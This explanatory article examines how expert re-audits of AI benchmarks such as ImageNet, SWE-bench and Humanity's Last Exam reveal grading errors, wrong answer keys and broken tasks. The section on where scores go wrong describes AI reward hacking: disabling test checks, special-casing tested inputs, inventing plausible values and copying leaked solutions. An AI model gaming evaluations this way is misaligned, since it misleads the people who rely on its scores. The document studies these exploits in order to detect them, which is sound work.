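# Slow expert re-audits of AI benchmarks and what they show routine grading misses

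## What routine grading checks and how a re-audit tests it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method for judging whether an AI system has done each one correctly. Researchers run a model on the tasks, mark every attempt, and publish the share that passed as the model's score. A benchmark may have thousands of tasks, and researchers must mark a new set of attempts for each model, so they need a quick method. Routine grading may compare answers with a key, run automated tests, or rely on a brief look by a person or another AI model.

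A re-audit is a more careful review of items that routine grading, or an earlier review, had already settled. Experts have re-audited photograph labels, exam questions, code changes and records of AI agents at work, and the rates they measured often differed from those first published. Most of the differences come from false passes, where the grader accepts work that is wrong, incomplete or the product of a trick, and false fails, where the grader rejects correct work. Papers on benchmarks often call these "false positives" and "false negatives".

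### Answer keys, tests and quick reviews

An answer key holds one correct answer per question, and a program compares the model's response with it. The program can mark a correct response wrong because of its format. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* gives the example of a grader that accepts only "4" and rejects "$4.00". The article also describes a human check of how a public leaderboard had graded the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. About 30 were invalid, and in 93.3% of those the fault lay in the automatic grading rather than in the question or the key. The benchmark's flaws also affected some models more than others. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before a revision and second from the top after it.

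Looser matching can instead accept wrong answers. Some graders only search the response for the correct string. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, warn that a model can then pass by listing every possible answer, and that the search may accept the right words even with a "not" beside them.

Automated tests run the AI's work or inspect its effects. They suit agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent's closing message is poor evidence of success. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, and the test should check whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic lists speed, low cost and reproducibility among the strengths of such tests. Their main weakness is that they reject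 valid solutions the test's writer did not expect.

Some work, such as a research report, has no single right form, so a person or a language model grades it against a list of criteria. Anthropic would calibrate every other method against expert readers, but they are slow and expensive. A model is cheaper but can give a different verdict on a second reading. Benchmarks also combine methods. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a set of 56 physics research tasks, first runs programmed tests and then has an AI reviewer apply a list of essential criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the tests in 45.8% of its attempts and both stages in 27.4%, so the choice of grader alone can change a score by 18 points.

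### How SWE-bench grades a code change

Several of the cases below concern SWE-bench or benchmarks modelled on it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench from the public history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers develop software publicly. Users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. A programmer responds with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. After further checks, they had 2,294 tasks.

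They split each pull request into the change to the software, which became the reference patch (or gold patch), and the change to the tests, which became the basis of the grader. They then ran the tests before and after applying the reference patch. A test that fails before and passes after presumably detects the problem described in the issue, and every task has at least one of these. Tests that pass both times check behaviour that the fix should not change, and the median task has 51 of these.

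The AI receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and edits the code. The grading program applies the edit and runs both groups of tests, which the AI has not seen. It marks the task as resolved only if every test passes.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a simple case from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The hidden test calls the function on that same input and checks that it returns the right expression, so any correct fix should pass.

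In other tasks, a test may check a detail that the issue never mentions, so a valid fix fails. Both the 2024 human screening of SWE-bench and the 2026 re-audit looked for such tests. OpenAI also attributes false fails to issue texts too vague to act on and to software environments in which the tests fail whatever the AI writes. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude tasks whose tests call functions that only the reference patch introduces, since nobody could guess the names. Environment failures are harder to remove. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* has a separate line for likely infrastructure failures, such as a browser that never started, but those attempts also stay in the counts of unresolved tasks and errors. The AI can also cause a mismatch. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that its prompt tells models to leave the tests alone, because a model might otherwise reorganise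 the code in a conceptually correct way and still fail the project's original tests.

False passes come from gaps in the tests. The grader draws its tests only from the files that the original pull request touched. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that a patch can pass these tests and still introduce a bug they don't cover. They cite work in which researchers ran a project's whole test suite and found that some AI patches broke other tests. Adding tests is only a partial remedy, because stricter tests reduce false passes but increase false fails. Brand and Denain note that a test strict enough to catch every bad patch may be one that only the reference patch can pass.

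### Three places where a score can go wrong

A score can be wrong because the task or label is faulty, the verdict is faulty, or the AI passed by illegitimate means. Only the last is an exploit, also called reward hacking, in which the AI gets a high score through a weakness in the task or grader instead of by doing the intended work.

Zhu and colleagues treat a task as valid if an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the ability the task is meant to measure. Some airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, fail this condition. They contain deliberately impossible requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, which a good agent should recognise and decline. Because these tasks give the same mark for doing nothing as for refusing correctly, a trivial program that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for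 an agent built on GPT-4o.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) separated wrong verdicts from broken tasks in a sample of 150 real attempts by agents that operate web browsers and desktop programs. The attempts came from five benchmarks, which had scored all of them as failures. In 16 attempts (10.7%), the agent had done the job and the grader was wrong. For example, one agent had correctly listed the five book recommendations the task asked for. Another 7 (4.7%) were broken tasks, including a request for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. Five remained unclear and 122 were genuine failures. Wrong verdicts and broken tasks together made up 15.3% of the sample (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). This figure depends on the mix of benchmarks, since one of the five had no detected wrong verdicts in 24 attempts.

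A model can exploit a benchmark while both the task and the verdict look sound. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) observe that an agent that makes up a plausible value scores the same as one that computed it. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman divide such cases into two groups. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer, for example in a newer version of the same code online. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, for example by disabling the checks in a test. Grader gaming also includes special-casing, where the model writes code that returns the expected output for the tested inputs without solving the general problem.

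The US standards agency NIST, which houses the centre where Hamin and Edelman work, judges cheating by what the evaluator intended, not by whether the model "knew" it was cheating. If a model reached the result by an unintended route, the benchmark did not measure what its designers wanted. Exploits also distort comparisons between models, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions scores lower than one that does not. Broken tasks and wrong verdicts can push a score up or down, whereas exploits inflate it.

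### Miss rate and residual error rate

Two fractions describe how well a check works, and they are easy to confuse. For example, a hypothetical check covers 1,000 items, of which 100 are flawed. It catches 80 of the flawed items and clears the other 920 items.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the check | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Cleared by the check | 20 | 900 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

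The miss rate is the share of flawed items that the check missed, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The residual error rate is the share of cleared items that are flawed, here the same 20 out of 920, or 2.2%. If the items are code changes from an AI and the check is a set of hidden tests, those 20 are the false passes.

The residual error rate depends heavily on how many items were flawed to begin with. If only 10 of the 1,000 are flawed and the check again catches 80% of them, it clears 992 items, 2 of them flawed, and the residual error rate falls to 0.2%. If 500 are flawed, it clears 600 items, 100 of them flawed, and the rate is almost 17%. The miss rate is 20% in both cases. A low residual error rate can therefore come from a good check or from material with few flaws. A re-audit that examines only cleared items measures the residual error rate, and calculating the miss rate from it requires further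 figures and sometimes an estimate.

The rate of false fails also depends on the denominator. Experts for *FrontierPhysics* reviewed 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra. The grader had passed 25 and failed 143, and the experts found that nine of the failed attempts should have passed, which raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. (After the team repaired faulty tasks and re-ran or regraded the affected attempts, the ordinary grader gave 19.6%.) Those nine errors are 5.4% of all attempts and 6.3% of the failures. If all 25 passes were correct, the errors are also 26% of the 34 attempts that should have passed.

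### How a re-audit differs from the first check

A re-audit can improve on the first check in four ways: more time per item, more expertise, more information and wider coverage.

A reviewer with enough time can follow a long solution to the end instead of comparing its last line with an answer key. For *FrontierPhysics*, each task's contributor read the model's records and output files and wrote an account of where the model went wrong. A second group checked these accounts against the records. The team concluded that finding false fails takes both time and knowledge of the field.

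Expertise matters when a layperson cannot see the flaw. A native speaker who reviewed ThaiExam, a benchmark drawn from Thai examinations, found that scanning software had confused the similar-looking Thai numerals for seven and three, which changed the meaning of questions and made their answer keys wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), specialists re-graded leading physics benchmarks and found that many of the apparent failures came from grader errors, incorrect reference solutions and ambiguous questions. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the reviewers were maintainers, who decide what enters a software project.

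The additional information is usually the transcript, the full record of an agent's actions, outputs and, where available, reasoning during one attempt. Most graders use only the end product. Sediqin and colleagues instead traced each answer value in a passing run to the output of a command, an input file, or the agent's own typing. A correct value with no computation behind it is suspicious. They acknowledge that this method can miss an invented number that passes through a script, because it looks like a computed one.

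Coverage concerns which items anyone reviews. Dong and colleagues examined only recorded failures, so their audit could not find false passes. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the automated tests, and the analysis assumed they would have merged none of the patches that failed. Even within the chosen group, reading everything may be impractical. CAISI, the NIST centre, warns that reading transcripts by hand can take prohibitively long and that spot checks may miss rare behaviour such as cheating.

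Auditors therefore often use a quick first filter to choose which questions people will review. The Stanford group's filter flags questions with unusual statistical patterns in models' results, such as those that strong models fail and weak ones pass. On the benchmark where the filter did best, experts confirmed that 84% of the top flagged questions were invalid. On GSM8K, though, no single statistic found all the known bad questions, and flawed questions that the filter misses stay in the benchmark because nobody reviews them.

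Each case below raises the question of which of these four differences changed the score. Often several changed at once, and sometimes the AI system's set-up changed too. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random elements that made an exact match impossible. After repairs, the score was 95%. But Anthropic had also moved the model to a less restrictive scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent, so an unknown part of the 53-point gain came from the scaffold rather than from changes to grading.

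## ImageNet labels: crowd workers at 5 seconds an image, experts at 67

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. In its most common version, each photograph has one of 1,000 labels, such as "barbershop", "tick" or "suspension bridge", and a classifier gets a point when its first guess matches the label. The official test set's labels are not public, so researchers usually report accuracy on the validation set, which has 50,000 images, 50 for each label.

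These labels came from a quick process. ImageNet's builders searched the web for each category name and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to say whether each image contained the object. The workers had no special knowledge of snakes or crabs. Because they checked a proposed label instead of choosing one, a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse could enter the collection under any of the three names, depending on which search had found it.

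In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller re-checked ImageNet and nine other datasets. An automated filter picked out suspicious items, and crowd workers spent about 5 seconds on each. Then, for ImageNet only, experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each of 1,934 images, about half of which the filter had not flagged. The estimated share of wrong ImageNet labels rose from 6% to about 20%. The experts reviewed both images the crowd had judged and images nobody had re-checked, so the study can separate the effect of extra time from that of wider coverage.

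### How the filter chose images

The filter was confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang developed in *Confident Learning* (2019) to find wrong labels without a set of known correct ones. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) ranks it among the most prominent methods of its kind. Confident learning compares each label with a classifier's predictions in three steps.

The first step is to have a classifier give each image a probability for every possible label. The classifier must not have trained on that image, because it might then repeat a wrong label it had memorised. For ImageNet, Northcutt and his co-authors used a ResNet-50 classifier already trained on ImageNet's separate training set. For most of the other datasets, they used cross-validation, training a classifier on part of the data and predicting labels for the rest, in rotation.

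The second step estimates how many labels are wrong. A classifier may be habitually more confident about some labels than others, so the method sets each label's threshold to the average probability the classifier gives that label across the images that carry it. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog". If an image labelled "fox" gets 0.10 for fox and 0.85 for dog, it clears only the dog threshold, so the method counts it as labelled fox but probably a dog. An image with 0.45 for fox and 0.40 for dog clears neither threshold, so the method leaves it out. If an image clears several thresholds, the method picks the label with the highest probability.

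Of 50 images labelled "fox", perhaps 36 count as foxes, 4 as dogs and 10 as neither. The method scales the 40 counted images up to 50 to estimate 45 foxes and 5 dogs. Doing the same for every label produces a table with the given labels down the side and the estimated true labels across the top. The diagonal holds the labels that are probably right, and the other cells hold the estimated errors. For ImageNet, the off-diagonal total was 5,440 images, or 10.9% of the validation set.

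The third step selects the images to flag. The method calculates a margin for each image, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. The suspicious fox has a margin of 0.10 − 0.85 = −0.75. The method then ranks all the images by margin and flags the lowest ones, up to the number the table predicts.

Confident learning assumes that every image has one true label, and that the chance of a mistake depends on that label but not on the individual photograph. Photos of dogs may often be mislabeled "fox", for instance, but a blurry photo is no more likely to be than a sharp one. Under these assumptions and some conditions on the predicted probabilities, *Confident Learning* proves that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. The method also did well in a test designed to meet the assumption about mistakes. The researchers took CIFAR-10,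 a set of tiny images in ten classes, and switched 20% or 40% of the training labels at random between chosen pairs of classes. They then ran several variants of the method, four of which found between 78% and 96% of the switched labels.

### Five crowd workers per flagged image

The filter only flags possible errors, so people had to check them. Northcutt and his co-authors showed each flagged image to five Mechanical Turk workers, next to sample images for the given label and for the label the classifier predicted instead. Each worker chose the first label, the second, both or neither, without knowing which was the original. The team counted the original label as an error unless at least three of the five workers chose it alone. An image that showed both objects therefore also counted as an error, even though its label was true.

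On ImageNet, the workers confirmed 2,916 of the 5,440 flagged images as errors, or 5.8% of the validation set. A majority chose the alternative label for 1,428 of these, both labels for 597, and neither for 293. No option won a majority for the other 598. The remaining 2,524 flagged images kept their original labels, so nearly half of the filter's flags were false positives.

Error rates averaged at least 3.3% across the ten datasets, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million doodles from an online game. These figures are minimums because the workers saw only the items the filter had flagged. For QuickDraw and a set of Amazon reviews, the workers checked a random sample of the flagged items, and the team scaled up the result.

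### What extra time changed

For the expert review, the team drew one flagged and one unflagged image at random from each of the 1,000 classes. The filter had flagged nothing in 66 classes, so the sample had 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged images. The experts were the paper's three authors, with help from an experienced data labeller. They were not zoologists or botanists, but they looked up unfamiliar classes online. They did not know which images the filter had flagged, and they saw the images and the two labels in random order.

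At least two experts judged each image independently, for about 54 seconds. They agreed on 77% of the images. All the experts then discussed the other 438 until they reached a consensus, which took another 55 seconds per image on average.

| Verdict | Flagged images, crowd | Same images, experts | Unflagged images, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label correct | 481 | 548 | 840 |
| Alternative label correct | 205 | 165 | 32 |
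| Both labels apply | 92 | 122 | 91 |
| Neither label applies | 53 | 99 | 37 |
| No majority | 103 | – | – |
| Total | 934 | 934 | 1,000 |

Northcutt and colleagues report nearly equal error rates on flagged images, 42.2% for the crowd and 41.4% for the experts, who spent 13 times as long on each image. But the crowd's rate leaves out the 103 images without a majority, which the team had counted as errors in its main results. Including them raises the crowd's rate to 48.5%. On either count, the experts found no more errors in total than the crowd, despite their extra time, research and discussion. Individual verdicts may still have changed in both directions, since the published totals do not show how often the crowd and the experts agreed on the same image.

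The experts did assign different kinds of error. They chose "neither" for 99 images, against the crowd's 53, and accepted the classifier's alternative less often. One photograph labelled "tick" shows a camel spider, an arachnid with large pincers. The classifier suggested "scorpion" and the crowd accepted it, but a camel spider is neither a tick nor a true scorpion. Someone with five seconds can easily see that "tick" is wrong, but recognising that "scorpion" is also wrong takes longer. In such cases, an answer key corrected by the crowd would replace one wrong label with another.

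### What the filter had missed

The large change came from the unflagged images. The experts reviewed 1,000 of them and found label problems in 160, or 16%. The filter had left 44,560 images unflagged, or 89% of the validation set. If 16% of those had label problems, they contained about 7,130 errors, or 14% of all images. Adding the 2,916 errors that the crowd had confirmed gives about 10,050, or 20% of the validation set.

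By the same numbers, the first procedure missed 7,130 of roughly 10,050 errors, or 71%. Northcutt and colleagues wrote that their earlier analysis had "missed around 14% of the label errors", but the 14% is a share of the images. A reader who took the sentence literally would think the procedure had caught about six in seven errors, when it had caught about two in seven.

The miss rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 74% because it is estimated from a random sample of 1,000 unflagged images. The crowd's verdicts add some uncertainty too. If the crowd overcounted errors among all the flagged images as much as it did in the shared sample, the first procedure found fewer than 2,916 real errors and the miss rate was nearer 74%.

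The definition of an error matters more. In 91 of the 160 flawed unflagged images, both labels applied, so the original label was true but incomplete. The miss rate falls under stricter definitions:

| What counts as an error | Found in the first round | Estimated among unflagged images | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any label problem | 2,916 | 7,130 | 71% |
| Original label does not apply | 1,721 | 3,075 | 64% |
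| Alternative label is clearly right | 1,428 | 1,426 | 50% |

The last row covers the plainest mistakes, where one label is wrong and the other is right. The experts found these in 3.2% of unflagged images, which scales up to almost exactly the number the crowd had confirmed. The filter therefore probably missed around half of the errors it was best suited to find, though this estimate rests on only 32 images and the true share could be anywhere from about 42% to 58%.

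A wider check would have been fairly inexpensive. The workers earned $7.20 an hour, or about one cent per judgment, so five judgments on each of the 50,000 images would have cost about $2,500 in wages. The filter was still useful for deciding which images to check first, since a flagged image was 2.6 times as likely to be flawed as an unflagged one. But it missed most of the flawed images, so it was a poor way to estimate their total number.

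### What later relabelling found

Later teams relabelled the whole validation set, so they did not depend on a filter to choose images. The newest effort is ReImageNet, from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026). Seven trained annotators drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight and belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that showed nothing from any of the classes. They also found that 33.3% of images showed objects with more than one valid label.

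The 12% does not contradict the earlier 20%, because ReImageNet does not count a true but incomplete label as an error. The fair comparison is with the images in the 2021 study whose original label did not apply, which number about 4,800, or just under 10% of the set. The two studies differ much more on images with several labels. The 2021 reviewers could choose only the original label, one alternative suggested by a classifier, both, or neither, so they could not record a third object, or a second one that the classifier had not suggested.

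An older set of labels, ReaL, comes from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), in which human raters accepted or rejected labels that several models had proposed. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReaL with ReImageNet, leaving out images on which the ReImageNet annotators were unsure, and found that 15.7% of the original labels are wrong according to ReaL and 11.1% according to ReImageNet. Although both relabellings involved far more care than the original labelling, they agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

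Some of that disagreement comes from mistakes by the new annotators. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), an earlier stage of the ReImageNet work, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues relabelled 31,250 images, then rechecked the images where the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o differed from the new label. The annotators saw both answers without knowing the source of each. In about half of the disputed single-label cases, they replaced their own label with GPT-4o's or added GPT-4o's to it. These were the hardest images, so the figure is not an error rate for the whole set, but it shows how much a careful first pass can miss. Volkov and colleagues also had to revise their definitions repeatedly as new edge cases appeared, and they concluded that nobody can label a set of this size reliably in one pass.

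Annotators can lack subject knowledge as well as time, and the ReImageNet annotators were not wildlife experts. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 specialists with at least graduate-level education in the relevant field to check all 13,450 validation images of wild animals. The specialists found 12.3% of the labels wrong, with rates of 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles. In 16 classes, at least half of the images were mislabeled. Almost every photograph labeled "black-footed ferret", an endangered and nocturnal species, shows a pet ferret indoors. In the class "centipede", 60% of the images were mislabeled, and most of those showed millipedes or furry caterpillars. A careful layperson with a search engine might catch the pet ferrets, but kit foxes are harder to tell from their relatives, and the specialists rejected 92% of the images labeled "kit fox".

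### Why the classifier agreed with wrong labels

Mistakes like the ferret labels also help explain why the filter misses so many errors. A classifier trained on photographs with the same systematic mistake will probably call a pet ferret a black-footed ferret. Its prediction then matches the wrong label, so a filter that flags disagreements misses the error. In the CIFAR-10 test, by contrast, the researchers switched labels at random within each pair of classes, so most images of every class still had the right label and the classifier could learn what the class looked like.

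Guo measured how often classifiers agree with wrong labels by running 103 of them on the ImageNet validation set, with ReImageNet as the truth. The median classifier's top guess matched 47% of the wrong labels. ResNet-50, the type of classifier that Northcutt and colleagues had used, disagreed with about a quarter of all the labels, and 28% of the labels it disagreed with were wrong. By calculation, having people review that quarter of the images would catch roughly 60% of the wrong labels. Confident learning had flagged less than half as many images.

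A stricter filter flags fewer correct labels but misses more wrong ones. When Guo kept only the images that all 66 classifiers in his main group got wrong, 61% of them had wrong labels. But these images made up only 3.8% of the set and contained about a fifth of all the wrong labels.

The problem can get worse as models improve. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reviewed every label in a benchmark of 400,000 scanned documents and found about 10.5% of them wrong. The best published model matches 98.8% of the test labels. If the test set has the same error rate as the rest, the model must reproduce almost nine in ten of the wrong labels, even if all its disagreements are with wrong labels. A filter that flagged only this model's disagreements would miss all the errors it reproduces. Near-duplicates may be part of the reason, because 35% of the test documents have a close copy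 in the training set, and a model can learn the wrong label from the copy.

Confident learning's miss rate can differ from 71% on other datasets. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports tests on several versions of CIFAR-10, some with real human mistakes and some with artificial ones. The method's estimates of the error rate were between 70% and 101% of the true rate. On a version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it estimated 34.7% when the true rate was 41.3%. ImageNet is harder to filter because it has 1,000 classes, many of them nearly identical, and a third of its images fit more than one label. Someone who knew only the CIFAR results would have expected a much lower miss rate on ImageNet.

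### The effect on model rankings

In their 2021 study, Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 classifiers before and after correcting or removing the label errors they had found, and the overall order stayed largely the same. But it almost reversed on the 1,428 images where the crowd had chosen the alternative label. NASNet-large ranked first on the original labels of these images and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. NASNet-large had predicted the original wrong label on 19.6% of these images, and ResNet-18 on only 6.5%.

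The paper suggests that larger models learn the systematic mistakes in the labels more thoroughly. The way the images were chosen may also be part of the explanation. An image entered this group only if the crowd confirmed the alternative label that a ResNet-50 had proposed, which probably favours models that make similar predictions. ResNet-50 came second on the corrected labels.

The gain from ReImageNet's labels depends on the type of model. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model not specialised in ImageNet's original labels, went from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, which had trained on those original labels, went only from 91.3% to 91.4%. The gap between the two models shrank from 18.8 points to 13.7. Part of GPT-5.4's gain comes from more generous scoring, which accepts any valid label for an image with several objects.

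Label errors matter more in benchmarks built from images that models get wrong, because this selection also collects wrong labels. One such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, takes about half of its images from ImageNet. Guo found that 32% of those had no correct label among the answers the benchmark accepts. When he rescored the models using only the labels ReImageNet had found, the best model's accuracy rose by just one point, because it gained credit for right labels but lost credit for matching wrong ones. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

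## Exam questions re-checked against the scientific literature

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in 2025, when leading models already scored above 90% on older exams. Subject experts wrote the questions and gave each one an answer key and a rationale, which explains why the key is right.

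Checking an HLE answer may require redoing a long calculation or finding the right paper, whereas an ImageNet reviewer could often settle a label by looking at the photograph. HLE's first reviewers had only a few minutes for each question.

### How a question entered the exam

Question writers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) first had to show that leading AI models got their question wrong. Human reviewers then rated the question's difficulty and its fit with the subject, and a second round picked the best questions. The paper gives the review time as three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of a rationale if that would take more than five. After release, the organisers invited the public to report faulty questions through a bug bounty.

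Accepting only questions that models fail tends to raise the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key. If the models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, only 190 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 flawed questions also remain, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21% before any human reviewer sees the questions. FutureHouse, which later audited the exam, blamed this requirement for many of the errors it found.

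### FutureHouse's audit of biology and chemistry

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, ran its agent on HLE's biology and chemistry questions and found some of the answer keys puzzling. It then brought in experts in both fields to compare the answers and rationales with published evidence. In July 2025 it reported that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only questions in these subjects (95% confidence interval 25.3% to 32.7%). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as combining human review with AI analysis. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed both the human and AI checks.

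One disputed question is how long a drug remains usable after someone punctures, in a sterile environment, the ampule (a sealed glass container) that holds a single dose of it. The answer key gives one hour. Its rationale is that immediate use is best practice but the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for handling medicines, allows an hour.

FutureHouse read the relevant chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials and not to ampules, whose contents should be used at once. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found a likely source of the mistake, a slide on a California pharmacy website that could lead a reader to think the limit also covers ampules. AI research tools often give the same wrong answer, perhaps because they find the same slide. A filter that flagged answer keys only when an AI tool disagreed with them could therefore have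 missed this error.

Other cases are less clear. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objects that only five atoms of it have ever existed, that it is probably a solid, that some chemists doubt it is noble, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Someone who defines a noble gas by its column in the periodic table could still defend that answer.

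According to another answer key, adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, feed on nectar. FutureHouse found studies that reported aphids and sometimes pollen in the stomachs of related insects, but no good source for snakeflies eating nectar. It conceded that a keyword search might have missed a recorded case. This lack of support is a weaker reason to reject the key than the text of the standard was in the ampule case.

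### The exam makers' lower estimate

Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper, reporting that an expert review they had commissioned of biology, chemistry and health questions found a disagreement rate of about 18%. They report 15.4% for the whole exam. They call this "expert disagreement" rather than error and point out that physicians often disagree on complex health topics. They consider the rate in line with other benchmarks of similar difficulty.

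Seven of the eleven percentage points between 18% and 29% come from how many reviewers must object to a question. Phan and colleagues calculate that their 18% would rise to 25%, only just below FutureHouse's interval, if one expert's dissent were enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's.

Several differences could explain the other four points. The makers' sample included health questions, while FutureHouse's was limited to text-only biology and chemistry questions. FutureHouse looked for conflicts with published papers, whereas the makers checked whether experts disagreed with the answer. The organisers were also still correcting the exam after its release, so the two teams may not have seen the same answer keys.

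Neither counting rule is clearly more accurate. A lone dissenter may be mistaken or may be the only reviewer who knows the narrow topic. In the ampule case, two pharmacists who remembered the slide could outvote one who had read the standard. The makers' 18% may therefore omit some real errors, and FutureHouse's 29% may include some defensible answers.

Both figures are error rates that remained after the original review. Neither audit measured how many flawed questions the original reviewers had rejected, so neither shows what share of flawed questions the reviewers missed. The exam's makers have since started HLE-Rolling, a version they continue to update.

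### Repairing all 2,500 questions

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and rationale separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts weighed both kinds of evidence. They accepted a question unchanged only if they had positive grounds to think the problem and answer were sound. Two independent expert teams then proposed repairs to the flawed questions that seemed fixable, and a final group of experts chose between the repairs or combined them.

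The process left 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. The other 689 remained uncertain, often because the experts disagreed or the answer depended on an unstated assumption. Some of the revisions changed only the rationale, which doesn't affect scoring, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answer keys.

Zhai and colleagues then re-tested models on the text-only questions. The two right-hand columns cover only questions whose problem or answer had changed.

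| Model | All questions, original | All questions, after repair | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

Judging from these scores, roughly a quarter of the text-only questions needed repairs that could affect scoring, though some repairs only fixed notation. GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points overall and 38 points on the repaired questions. If its score on the rest stayed the same, the repaired questions made up about 26% of the set. The results for most of the other models imply the same share.

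The repairs narrowed some gaps between models but did not change their order. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. The repairs also made the models look less overconfident. HLE reports calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on the repaired questions. Much of its apparent overconfidence had come from questions with a faulty problem or answer key.

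Part of the gain in accuracy could be circular. The repair teams had access to the models' answers and model-written proposals, so some answer keys may have shifted towards the answers models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk but does not remove it.

### Two reviews of the physics questions

Zhai and colleagues had particular trouble checking physics questions. They could confirm only 30% of the problem statements as valid among the physics questions that failed their first stage, and most of the others remained uncertain.

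Later in 2026, Ansari and colleagues had physics PhD students review HLE questions in their own areas. The team gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 text-only physics questions, and the grader rejected every attempt on 98 of them. The reviewers attributed 86 of these failures to a faulty question or answer key, four to the grader, and eight to the model.

One faulty question asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle an observer sees between two stars. The answer key was −√2, but a cosine is never greater than 1, so the fraction cannot be negative. The question's writer had the correct algebra but made an arithmetic mistake in the last line. The correct answer is 2 − √2, which the model gave.

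Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions, and the model's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Almost all of this rise comes from the smaller number of questions, since 47.3% of 202 questions is about 96 correct answers and 78.7% of the remaining 116 is about 91. The reviewers had examined only questions the model failed, so any faulty question on which its answer happened to match the key stayed in. The higher score is probably closer to the model's ability on sound questions, but this selection method favours the model.

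The same team avoided most of this problem on CMT-Benchmark, which has 50 questions on condensed matter theory. Experts checked every question, repaired 29 and removed one. After these changes, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading method.

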